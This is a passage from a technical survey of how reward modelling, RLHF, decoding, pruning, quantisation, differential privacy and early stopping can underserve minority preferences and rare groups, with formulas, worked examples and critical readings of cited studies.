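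Most of the other improvements were much smaller. When the same model ranked answers for American demographic groups, the worst-served group scored 0.309, 0.312 and 0.315 under the three rules, all slightly below its score of 0.318 before reinforcement learning. For the two other models in that test, the minimum rule did best for the worst-served group. The models had at most 3 billion parameters. The scores measured agreement with another model's predictions of the survey answers, and those predictions may not match what people in each group think.

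A very small simulation provides the clearest numerical evidence for training separate reward models. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial raters, of whom 20 preferred short answers, 20 long ones and 20 technical ones. They sorted the raters' choices into three clusters and trained a simple reward model on each. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9 percent with a single reward model to 67.9 percent with three, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

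The paper calls one of these groups a majority, but all three are the same size, so the 15.9-point gap, if real, arose with balanced raters. However, the dataset has only 971 comparisons, which leaves about 80 per group for testing, too few to measure such a gap precisely. The single reward model was also less than 50 percent accurate, which is worse than chance, so some of the improvement may come from replacing an unusually poor baseline. The group with the highest accuracy under the single model had the lowest under its replacement, at 63.5 percent, even though its accuracy rose by 7.3 points.

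### Constraints on a single reward model

Another option is to keep one reward model and require it to agree with different groups about equally often. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds this requirement to the Bradley-Terry loss. The simplest version takes the probability that the reward model gives to each rater's actual choice, averages it within each group, and penalises differences between the groups' averages. Two other versions compare groups only among similar cases.

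In the example with groups A and B at 80/20, the ordinary reward model gives A's choices an average probability of 0.69 and B's choices 0.31. The two figures can be equal only at 0.5, where the reward model is indifferent between the answers. So if the groups disagree directly, the equality constraint has the same effect as balancing the panel. A reward model that also receives the rater's group as an input, which Choi and colleagues allow, could meet the constraint without becoming indifferent.

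Researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records raters' backgrounds, and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions where the text does not give enough information to answer, the simplest constraint reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.73 to 6.81 and barely changed accuracy. The other constraints reduced the score to 12.96 and 10.55.

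The comparison is with the original model, not a reward model trained on the same data without constraints, so training on PRISM may account for part of the reduction. BBQ also measures stereotyping rather than disagreement between raters, and a model can avoid stereotypes about older people but still write answers that older people dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting disagreement before trying to resolve it. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which half of the raters' choices were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. In one version of the model, the answers' content explained 89 percent of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent after training on the harm data alone, and 53 percent after training on both.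 The drop revealed a conflict between the two goals, even though the data had no labels for it.

A developer can then use the low end of each range as the reward, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly object to. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. Another version, which used the low end of the range, cut this to 13.4 percent but lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. Like Hashimoto and colleagues' robust loss, the method works without group labels. It also has a similar weakness, because a few careless or malicious raters can widen the range.

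### Who counts as a group

All of these remedies except the last depend on how someone divides the raters into groups. Srewa and colleagues use countries and American demographic categories, while Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups from the raters' choices but fix the number of groups at two. The division matters especially under a max-min rule, which ignores group size. Suppose one group wants answer A, another wants answer B, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Under the rule, the model gives each answer half the time, whether the groups are split 80/20 or 99/1. In the 99/1 case, average satisfaction falls from 0.99, when the model always gives the majority's answer, to 0.5, and only 1% of raters benefit. Anyone who can get a small faction recognised as a group therefore gains a lot of influence.

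Some preferences have a weaker claim to be represented than others. One of the simulated groups in the Tulu2-7B test wanted unfriendly answers, which is fairly harmless, but real raters may want insults or flattering falsehoods. Chakraborty and colleagues list poor training and weak quality control among the causes of disagreement between raters, so a method that gives every cluster of raters its own reward model could treat a shared mistake as a legitimate point of view. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than average utility does. That hurts the students who need the grant, but offers some protection when the people with the strongest feelings want something dangerous.

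Giving more weight to minorities therefore makes most sense for matters of taste or need, such as how long an answer should be or whether it should mention a grant. For factual questions, a group's disagreement is a reason to check the answer, but not to give that group a different one.

### Giving different people different answers

A model can give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case. Half of the users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite values. Every fixed mix of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, but a model with access to each user's type can reach 1. The impossibility result covers only models that use the same policy for everyone, so it does not apply if personalisation is possible.

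Their algorithm takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns from one comparison per user. It guarantees every group the distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. If a group's members mostly share a favourite answer, its distortion approaches 1. When the researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. That group's satisfaction therefore rose from about 78 to about 93 percent of what the best fixed mix of coffees for it would have provided.

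The guarantee requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. It also depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so the developer needs ten times as large an overall sample to cover a group with 1 percent of users as to cover one with 10 percent. Brodkey and colleagues prove that personalisation cannot improve on the old worst-case bound if the named groups do not predict what people want. In that case, the disagreement lies within each group, and the algorithm averages over it.

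Guessing which group a user belongs to is also risky. Yang found that models can recognise a user's dialect. But dialect is a poor guide to whether someone wants short answers or needs financial aid. Some choices also affect people other than the user, so the user's preferences alone cannot settle how a model should write a public article about a disputed election, or whether it should help someone write an insulting message.

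Personalisation can reduce the problem but can also hide it, because average satisfaction may rise while people whose group the system cannot identify still get the majority's answer. In the college example, an assistant that knew students' family incomes could mention the Pell Grant to those who need it. Students who have not given their income, perhaps because they do not know it matters, get the default answer, and the developer still has to choose one default for everybody.

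## How reinforcement learning and decoding turn a majority preference into the only answer

A tuned language model can stop giving the answer a minority prefers even when the reward model describes a divided population perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Please suggest a drink". Suppose 51 percent of people prefer coffee and 49 percent prefer tea. A correct Bradley-Terry reward model then scores coffee higher by log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. A language model that suggests coffee with probability q gets 0.04q more reward on average than one that always suggests tea. The average reward is highest at q = 1, so maximising reward alone leads the model to suggest coffee every time.

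*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports a similar result with a real model. Qwen 3.5 9B answered World Values Survey questions in the role of particular respondents, and its answers varied less than people's. Ziaei tried to restore the variety with reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer according to how common it was among real respondents in the same country. But a model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer. The standard deviation of its answers fell from 73 to 21 percent of the human figure, while its accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 percent.

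### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF does not maximise reward alone. It also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's answers y. Here π is the tuned model's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Training looks for

max over π of average r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

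π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this solution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no other π does better.

With two answers, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the population's odds to the power 1/β. The table shows the result for a population in which 60 percent prefer coffee.

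| Reference model suggests coffee | β | Tuned model suggests coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 80% | 1 | 86% |
| 20% | 1 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 94% |

Only the first row reproduces the population's preference. At β = 1, the reference model's odds count as much as the odds from people's choices, and they can favour either side. At β = 0.1, the reference model's odds hardly matter, because the formula raises the odds from people's choices to the tenth power.

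*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that published values of β usually lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999/0.0001. At 0.01, even the 51/49 preference becomes 98/2. The papers cited for this range date from 2022 to 2024, and some newer training recipes drop the penalty that β controls from their reinforcement learning stage.

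Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The drinks example supports the second view, because the collapse is complete without a penalty. But the penalty has a design fault, because β controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model. A developer who raises β to 1 to keep the minority's answer also keeps the model closer to the behaviour that tuning was meant to change.

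*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that no answer the reference model allows falls to exactly zero probability. In the 80/20 case, a user would still have to ask about a million times to see the minority's answer once.

The formula also assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot, on tasks where each answer is either valid or invalid. When β is small enough, training favours whichever achievable model gives valid answers more often, however much it differs from the reference model. The resulting model tends to give a narrow range of answers.

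Developers often combine scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness into one reward with fixed weights, which can disadvantage people who weigh those qualities differently. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if a person's weights favour a different answer, a model tuned on this reward with a weak enough penalty serves that person worse than a system that picks answers by their own weights.

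### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They emphasise the reference model's role. If the reference model gives one of two answers a probability of zero, the formula keeps it at zero whatever the reward. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the reference model nearly always gave one answer almost all of the probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even.

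They suspect that length is the reason, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks with every token. That makes the finding less alarming, since a long answer can be very improbable as an exact string even if the model often expresses the same view in other words.

Their remedy is preference matching, in which the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so a 60/40 preference produces coffee 60 percent of the time. They prove that training achieves this if it replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y):

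max over π of average [r(y) − log π(y)].

The average of this bonus is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the probability is more evenly spread.

The first version failed on real text. The bonus favours every possible string of tokens, and nearly all such strings are meaningless. OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, reached a perplexity above 2,300 on its own output, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and one answer from Llama-2-7B consisted of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. The researchers therefore gave the bonus only to text that is reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

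The evaluation used "preference matching divergence", which compares the tuned model's preference between two sampled answers with the reward model's preference. This divergence fell by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B.

| | Llama-2-7B, standard | Llama-2-7B, matching | OPT-1.3B, standard | OPT-1.3B, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence (lower is better) | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
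| Answer length in tokens | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.81 | 7.08 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |

The answers became more than twice as long, and their entropy fell, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. The 41 percent figure comes from a run with β = 0.1, in which the researchers divided the reward by β before using it as the target. This division had already sharpened the target tenfold, so the model got closer to an exaggerated version of people's preferences.

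Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into its two parts. A weight α rewards entropy, and a separate weight β keeps the answers plausible to the reference model. The solution is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) e^(r(y)/α).

If 60 percent of preferences favour coffee and the reference model answers "coffee" 80 percent of the time, the trained model answers "coffee" 63 percent of the time with α = 1 and β = 0.1, compared with 86 percent under the ordinary penalty at β = 1.

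The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model, using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model on people's choices without a separate reward model and has the same ideal solution as RLHF. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than sampling more randomly from an ordinary DPO model, on all nine combinations of measures they tried. But quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from values well below the proportional setting. The proof of proportional representation therefore applies to a setting that the researchers would not recommend for general use.

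### Decoding sharpens the distribution again

A tuned model produces probabilities, and a decoding rule uses them to pick each token. The rule is usually controlled by temperature. At temperature t, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the more likely one appears 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 88 percent at 0.2. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, so the more likely answer appears every time.

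For one-word answers, dividing the logits by the sampling temperature has the same effect as dividing the reward by β, so the two effects multiply. With an even reference model, tuning with β = 0.5 turns a 60/40 preference into 69/31, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 then turns that into 84/16.

For longer answers, greedy decoding favours the most probable wording, which may not express the most popular view. If "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 30 percent and "No" has 40 percent, greedy decoding outputs "No", even though the probability of agreeing is 60 percent.

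A temperature of 10 would in principle undo the effect of β = 0.1 on a one-word answer. But in longer text, each additional token is another chance for the model to produce nonsense. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a story written at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of computer code. Moderate temperatures avoid this problem but may change very little. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on survey answers, only 3.7 percent of its answers changed.

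Users of commercial models may not have even this control. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to answer 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with one word, eight times each. When Parikh repeated the test with a requested temperature of 0, the setting affected only 58 models. The other 47, including all the Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models since GPT-5, varied their answers as much as before. Of the 58, several of the most unusual models became much more conventional. WizardLM-2 fell from fifth to last in the ranking for unusual answers.

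### How far tuned models narrow opinions and answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models with US opinion surveys. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, the models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99 percent.

Ziaei measured this narrowing stage by stage in Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu 3 models built from it. Each model received short descriptions of survey respondents in twelve countries and, for each respondent, answered six questions as that person would. The untuned base model's answers varied 1.22 times as much as people's. After supervised tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then left the ratio at about 0.6.

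The ratio was about 1.2 in the base model, both for five rich Western countries and for the other seven. Supervised tuning reduced it to 0.81 for the Western countries and to 0.43 for the others. Further tuning on survey answers produced the study's most accurate model, at 57.9 percent, but reduced the ratio for Nigeria to 0.11.

Some narrowing is expected. The base model's answers varied more than people's do, so part of the variation it lost was probably noise. A short description also can't determine a person's answer, so even a perfect guesser who gave the single best answer for each description would have a ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below that, while those for the Western countries were well above it. All the prompts were in English, which may have contributed to the difference.

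A model can also estimate how opinion is divided and still fail to reproduce that division in its answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their tuned versions give interviews as members of the US public, then sorted the replies into the answer options of a survey on economic issues. The base models came closer to the real distribution in every comparison, even though the tuned models were sampled at a temperature of 1.5. When the researchers asked for the percentages directly, the tuned models were generally more accurate. The tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twofold, so simulated Republicans would rarely hold opinions untypical of their party.

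Newer models show similar narrowing on trivial questions. In Parikh's census, which included GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, "oak" made up 95 percent of all answers to "Name a tree", while 31 percent of people in an earlier study named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. When naming fruits, 14 percent of people said "orange" first, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

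The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. It also shows that the answer that remains need not be the one people give most often. With one vote per model, the models' most common answer matched the people's in only 5 of 14 categories.

Supervised tuning often causes most of the loss of variety in a model's answers, which complicates the case against reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They measured how much repeated answers varied in meaning on 15 tasks. The Think version, whose supervised examples came from two other models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised tuning and 4 percent in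 DPO, then regained 4 percent in reinforcement learning. The Instruct version, whose examples came from more varied sources, lost 38, 23 and 5 percent in the same three stages.

The formula for the penalised solution applies most directly to the DPO stage, so it explains at most part of the loss. The reinforcement learning stage did not test the formula, because it used checkable answers and no KL penalty. Supervised tuning lacks the formula's exponent, but it teaches a model to imitate its examples. If those examples come from preference-tuned models, they may pass on the earlier narrowing.

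### When a single answer is the right result

For factual questions, sharpening is often what a developer wants. If 60 percent of raters choose the correct answer, a model that gives that answer 98 percent of the time is better than one that reproduces the raters' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues add that raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error, which favouring the majority helps to remove.

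The argument for choosing a model's most frequent answer depends on that answer being right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and chose the most frequent one. For every model, this was less accurate than using a single greedy answer.

They also measured variety among correct answers only, to separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the lost variety was among correct solutions, so tuning had mostly removed errors. The share was 57 to 64 percent on mathematics problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions, so tuning had also removed many acceptable answers. On prompts about values and controversial topics, the Think version lost 78 percent of its variety. Contested questions have no answer key, so this method cannot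 show how much of that loss was error.

Whether variation in answers counts as error depends on what the user is asking for as well as on the subject. Ziaei's study includes a question on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model tuned on survey answers chose 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents, but real respondents averaged 2.2 in Nigeria and 3.4 in Kenya. The uniform answer is right as moral advice but badly wrong as a simulation of the survey, and it would mislead a charity deciding where to campaign against domestic violence.

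Proportional sampling does not settle contested questions either, since each user would get one opinion at random. A reply that explained both sides would often serve people better, but a model that gave this reply every time would look collapsed by the measures in these studies, even though it left out neither side.

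## What compression, privacy protection and shorter training cost rare groups

Developers may also want a model to fit on a phone, keep people's data private, or cost less to train. Meeting any of these aims usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and developers tend to accept the loss if average accuracy barely changes. But accuracy for a small group can fall much further than the average.

Hooker's 2021 essay on model design draws on experiments that change one design choice, keep the training data the same, and compare results on common and rare cases. The experiments therefore test the weak form of the claim, that design widens a gap already created by uneven data. Most of the experiments use images.

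### Pruning

Pruning sets a share of a network's parameters, or weights, to zero, which saves storage and computation. The standard method removes the weights closest to zero, usually in steps while training continues. It looks only at a weight's size, but size partly reflects how often a feature occurs. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the examples and its ideal weight is 1. With a penalty on large weights, training minimises

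(p/2)(w − 1)² + (λ/2)w²,

which is lowest at w = p/(p + λ). If λ is 0.01, a feature found in 90 percent of examples gets a weight of 0.99, and one found in 1 percent gets 0.5. Pruning removes the rare feature first, although both matter equally to the examples that contain them.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, affects some classes more than others in networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared the change in each class's accuracy with the change in overall accuracy. Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 percent, and 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than that. Removing 90 percent lowered overall accuracy to 72.6 percent,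 and the number of such classes rose to 637. About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so the 68 found at 30 percent pruning are weak evidence of an uneven effect, but chance cannot explain 637. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain.

Pruning 90 percent of the weights changed the networks' most common answer for about a tenth of the test images. Those images were already hard for unpruned networks, which got only 40 percent of a sample right. In a study, 85 participants judged 20 percent of the affected images to have a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. Some of what pruning removes is therefore the networks' ability to reproduce labelling mistakes.

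*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined how compression affects groups of people, using networks that judged whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Only 0.85 percent of the training images showed blond men. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. The paper emphasises that the rate of wrongly labelling men as blond rose by 49.5 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for women. The comparison is less clear-cut when these increases are applied to the original error rates.

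| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond people missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Results were worse for men on the first measure and for women on the second, while total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both. The rarity of blond men does not easily explain the first row either, because those errors concern non-blond men, who are common. The clearest disparity is between older and young men. Total errors rose by 49 percent for older men and 8 percent for young men.

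The damage also depends on how carefully developers prune. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) used the same photographs and type of network, but trained for 100 passes through the data instead of about 16 and had each network predict 40 attributes at once. They also compared weights across the whole network, instead of within each layer, when choosing which to remove. Average accuracy rose slightly, even when they removed 99 percent of the weights.

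Their main measure was how much a network exaggerates the link between a group and an attribute. If women are 60 percent of the people with wavy hair but 65 percent of those the network labels as having it, the exaggeration is 0.05. In networks trained on several attributes jointly, the exaggeration hardly changed until pruning had removed 90 to 95 percent of the weights, and then it grew. Networks trained on a single attribute exaggerated about as much before pruning as the most heavily pruned joint networks did, and pruning them made little difference. A finding of "no added bias" can thus mean that the original model was already badly biased.

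### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The simplest method, for N bits, sets a step size

s = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of s. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step at 8 bits is about 0.006 and almost nothing is lost. At 4 bits it is 0.1, so every weight smaller than 0.05 becomes zero. At 2 bits it is 0.7, and every weight smaller than 0.35 disappears. Very coarse rounding therefore works much like pruning, and patterns that depend on small weights go first.

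Rounding weights to moderate precision affects fewer classes than pruning. In the ImageNet study, storing weights in 8 bits shifted accuracy on 119 classes, while overall accuracy was at most slightly reduced, at 76.5 percent. This saves about as much space as removing three quarters of the 32-bit weights, but pruning 70 percent of them shifted accuracy on 372 classes.

Better methods give each small block of weights its own step size. Some also run sample text through the model, a step called calibration, to find the weights that need the most precision. The sample is often entirely English, so weights that matter mainly for other languages may get less precision.

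Quantisation matters most in practice for language models, because it lets people run them on cheap hardware. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) covered translation between English and 55 languages. The table gives some of their results.

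| Model and test | Precision | Better-served languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (103 billion), three kinds of test | 4 bits, coarse steps | −0.7% (Latin script) | −1.9% (other scripts) |
| Command R+, same tests | 4 bits, fine steps | −0.4% (Latin script) | −0.7% (other scripts) |
| Command R (35 billion), mathematics | 4 bits, fine steps | −2.2% (English) | −13.1% (five others) |
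| Command R+, mathematics | 4 bits, fine steps | −4.4% (English) | −3.0% (five others) |
| Qwen3 8B, translation from English | 2 bits | −2 points (Japanese, French) | up to −17 points (Bengali, Malayalam) |

The two rows on mathematics show opposite results, although the models come from the same family and the method is the same. In the larger model, English lost slightly more. Marchisio and colleagues also compared the 103-billion-parameter model's losses across nine languages with the amount of text each language has in a large web collection, which they used as a stand-in because the real training mixture is secret. The amount of text explained 24 percent of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63 percent at 4 bits with coarse steps.

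Automatic tests may miss part of the damage. Native-level speakers compared answers from the original Command R+ and its 4-bit version on 150 difficult prompts per language. In Japanese, they preferred the 4-bit version in 42 percent of comparisons, a relative drop of 16.0 percent from the 50 percent expected of equal models. Automatic tests had found a loss of 1.7 percent in Japanese, but the two figures measure different things, and with 150 prompts, chance could just about produce a gap as large as the one in the human ratings. The ratings also did not divide by writing system, since French did as badly as Japanese, while Spanish and Korean both lost much less.

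In Marie and Fujita's translation tests, languages that started with lower scores generally lost more from compression. At 4 bits, with the best of the four methods they tried, Qwen3 8B lost 0.1 points in Japanese and 1.5 in Malayalam, while the 32-billion-parameter version had no measurable loss in Malayalam. The researchers caution that their translation score is not comparable between languages, so small differences between losses mean little, but a contrast between 2 and 17 points is hard to dismiss. Calibrating on Bengali instead of English helped translation involving Bengali at 2 bits but made almost no difference at 4.

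This fits the results of *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), in which calibrating on English did not disproportionately harm other languages and calibrating on those languages brought no significant benefit. The experiments used a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a method that Marie and Fujita also found to be mild.

*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quantising OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS lowered its score on a set of Bangla science questions from 58.4 to 26.8 percent, while Llama and Qwen models lost almost nothing. The questions have four options, so 26.8 percent is close to guessing, and the quantised model may have stopped working in English as well as Bangla. The comparison has no English results, so it cannot show whether quantisation harmed Bangla more.

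*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports severe losses in some languages with little training text, but some scores were already too low to show further damage. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6 percent in Hindi on a test where guessing gives 10. In Arabic it lost only 2.7 percent. The paper also reports that the languages a model knows best can degrade about as much as less familiar ones, and suggests that rounding may sometimes spare the smaller weights that less familiar languages depend on. The usual explanation is that rounding damages those weights. There is no direct evidence for either explanation from inside a language model.

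Some of the lost quality can be recovered. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) adds a small trained correction for each language to models stored at 3 bits. The corrections removed 70 to 83 percent of the increase in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, and 36 to 54 percent in French and Spanish, where the increase had been smaller. On one of the two models, a single correction for all languages did almost as well on average, but separate corrections were 3 to 9 points better for languages unlike English.

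### Differential privacy

Models can memorise training data, and people have extracted credit card numbers from language models, according to Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. For two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single example, and any set A of possible results, a training procedure M must satisfy

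P(M(d) in A) ≤ e^ε P(M(d′) in A) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy changes each training step. The algorithm computes a gradient for every example, clips (shortens) any gradient longer than a fixed bound, and adds random noise to the sum. Rare examples tend to have long gradients because the model predicts them badly, so clipping shortens them more. With a bound of 1, it removes two thirds of a gradient of length 3 and eleven twelfths of one of length 12. The noise is equally strong whether a pattern appears in two examples or two hundred, so it obscures rare patterns more easily.

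Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, separated the effects of gradient clipping and added noise using images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone, so a batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and nearly thirty of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97 percent accuracy on 8s and 99 percent on 2s. Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on 8s to 93 percent. Together they reduced accuracy to 77 percent on 8s and 98 percent on 2s.

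According to the researchers, large gradients can overcome noise, and clipped gradients can still add up over many steps, but gradients that are both small and noisy do neither. More training did not close the gap. Since 8s make up about a tenth of the test images, a 20-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by only about two points.

The same paper includes a dialect experiment with 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. A sentiment classifier trained with privacy protection stayed almost perfect on the standard tweets but lost much more accuracy on the African American English ones. To speed up training, the researchers had added to 90 percent of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect group. The classifier may therefore have failed to learn a rare emoji rather than failed to understand the dialect.

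Their test of next-word prediction, on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, partly contradicts the general pattern. Private training hurt users with medium-sized vocabularies, made little difference to those with large ones, and helped those with very small ones. Users in the last group mostly wrote emoji and symbols. The researchers had replaced these with a single "unknown" token, which a model that favours common tokens predicts easily.

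Later work on language models mostly measures stereotypes instead of accuracy. Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, trained GPT-2 further on books and found that privacy had little or no effect on gender bias. On a test of stereotyped associations, where 50 is neutral, the original model and the private one both scored 66.2. On a test of gender and professions they scored 43.7 and 43.6, while a model trained on the same books without privacy scored 59.1. The result may mean only that the private model learned little, because it used batches 16 times as large over the same number of passes and so made far fewer updates. Men and women are also not a numerical majority and minority in this text, so the mechanism in the digit experiment should have less effect.

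*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) examines VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters that had privacy protection throughout pretraining. On one benchmark, VaultGemma preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58.0 percent of pairs, compared with 63.0 percent for an ordinary model of the same size. Results on longer generated text were mixed, and on two other kinds of task the models performed too badly for the results to be informative. VaultGemma has no exact non-private counterpart, and the ordinary model belongs to a newer family, so privacy may not be the only cause of the differences.

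A model can stereotype less and still work worse for rare groups. The clipping and noise used in private training can weaken a common association between women and nursing, and can in the same way weaken what the model learns from a few thousand pages in a small language. Testing whether this happens would require comparing each group's loss in matched models trained with and without privacy protection, which neither study does.

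### Early stopping

Ending training early saves money and can prevent overfitting, but it can leave rare patterns less well learned than common ones. Training minimises the average loss, so a pattern found in a share p of the examples affects the parameter updates in proportion to p. In the simplest model, where each pattern has its own parameter, the fraction of a pattern's initial error that remains after time t is e^(−pt). Suppose one pattern appears in 90 percent of examples and another in 10 percent. When the error on the common pattern has fallen by 99 percent, the error on the rare one has fallen by only 40 percent. The average error has already fallen by 93 percent, so a developer watching it may see little reason to continue. Reducing the error on the rare pattern by 99 percent would take nine times as long. Most language models train with methods that adjust the step size for each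 parameter, which probably makes the difference less extreme.

In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored images by how often networks that had not trained on them classified them correctly, using 2,000 networks for each of several amounts of training data. Images with high scores resemble many others of their class. Networks learned these images early in ordinary training and low-scoring ones late, and the relation was strong enough that learning speed could replace the score, which takes far more computation.

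The low-scoring images included unusual objects, such as a fallen bottle, but also ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Stopping training early therefore leaves some rare cases unlearned and avoids memorising some errors, and the training curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. For some ambiguous images, a larger training set made the networks more likely to be wrong, because the regular cases made them favour the usual answer. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" as they hear more regular verbs.

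In language models, longer training seems to help less than this mechanism suggests. Held and colleagues found that it barely changed the gaps they measured between varieties of English. It also cannot help much when a model has no spare capacity to learn a pattern, as with the invented biographies in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

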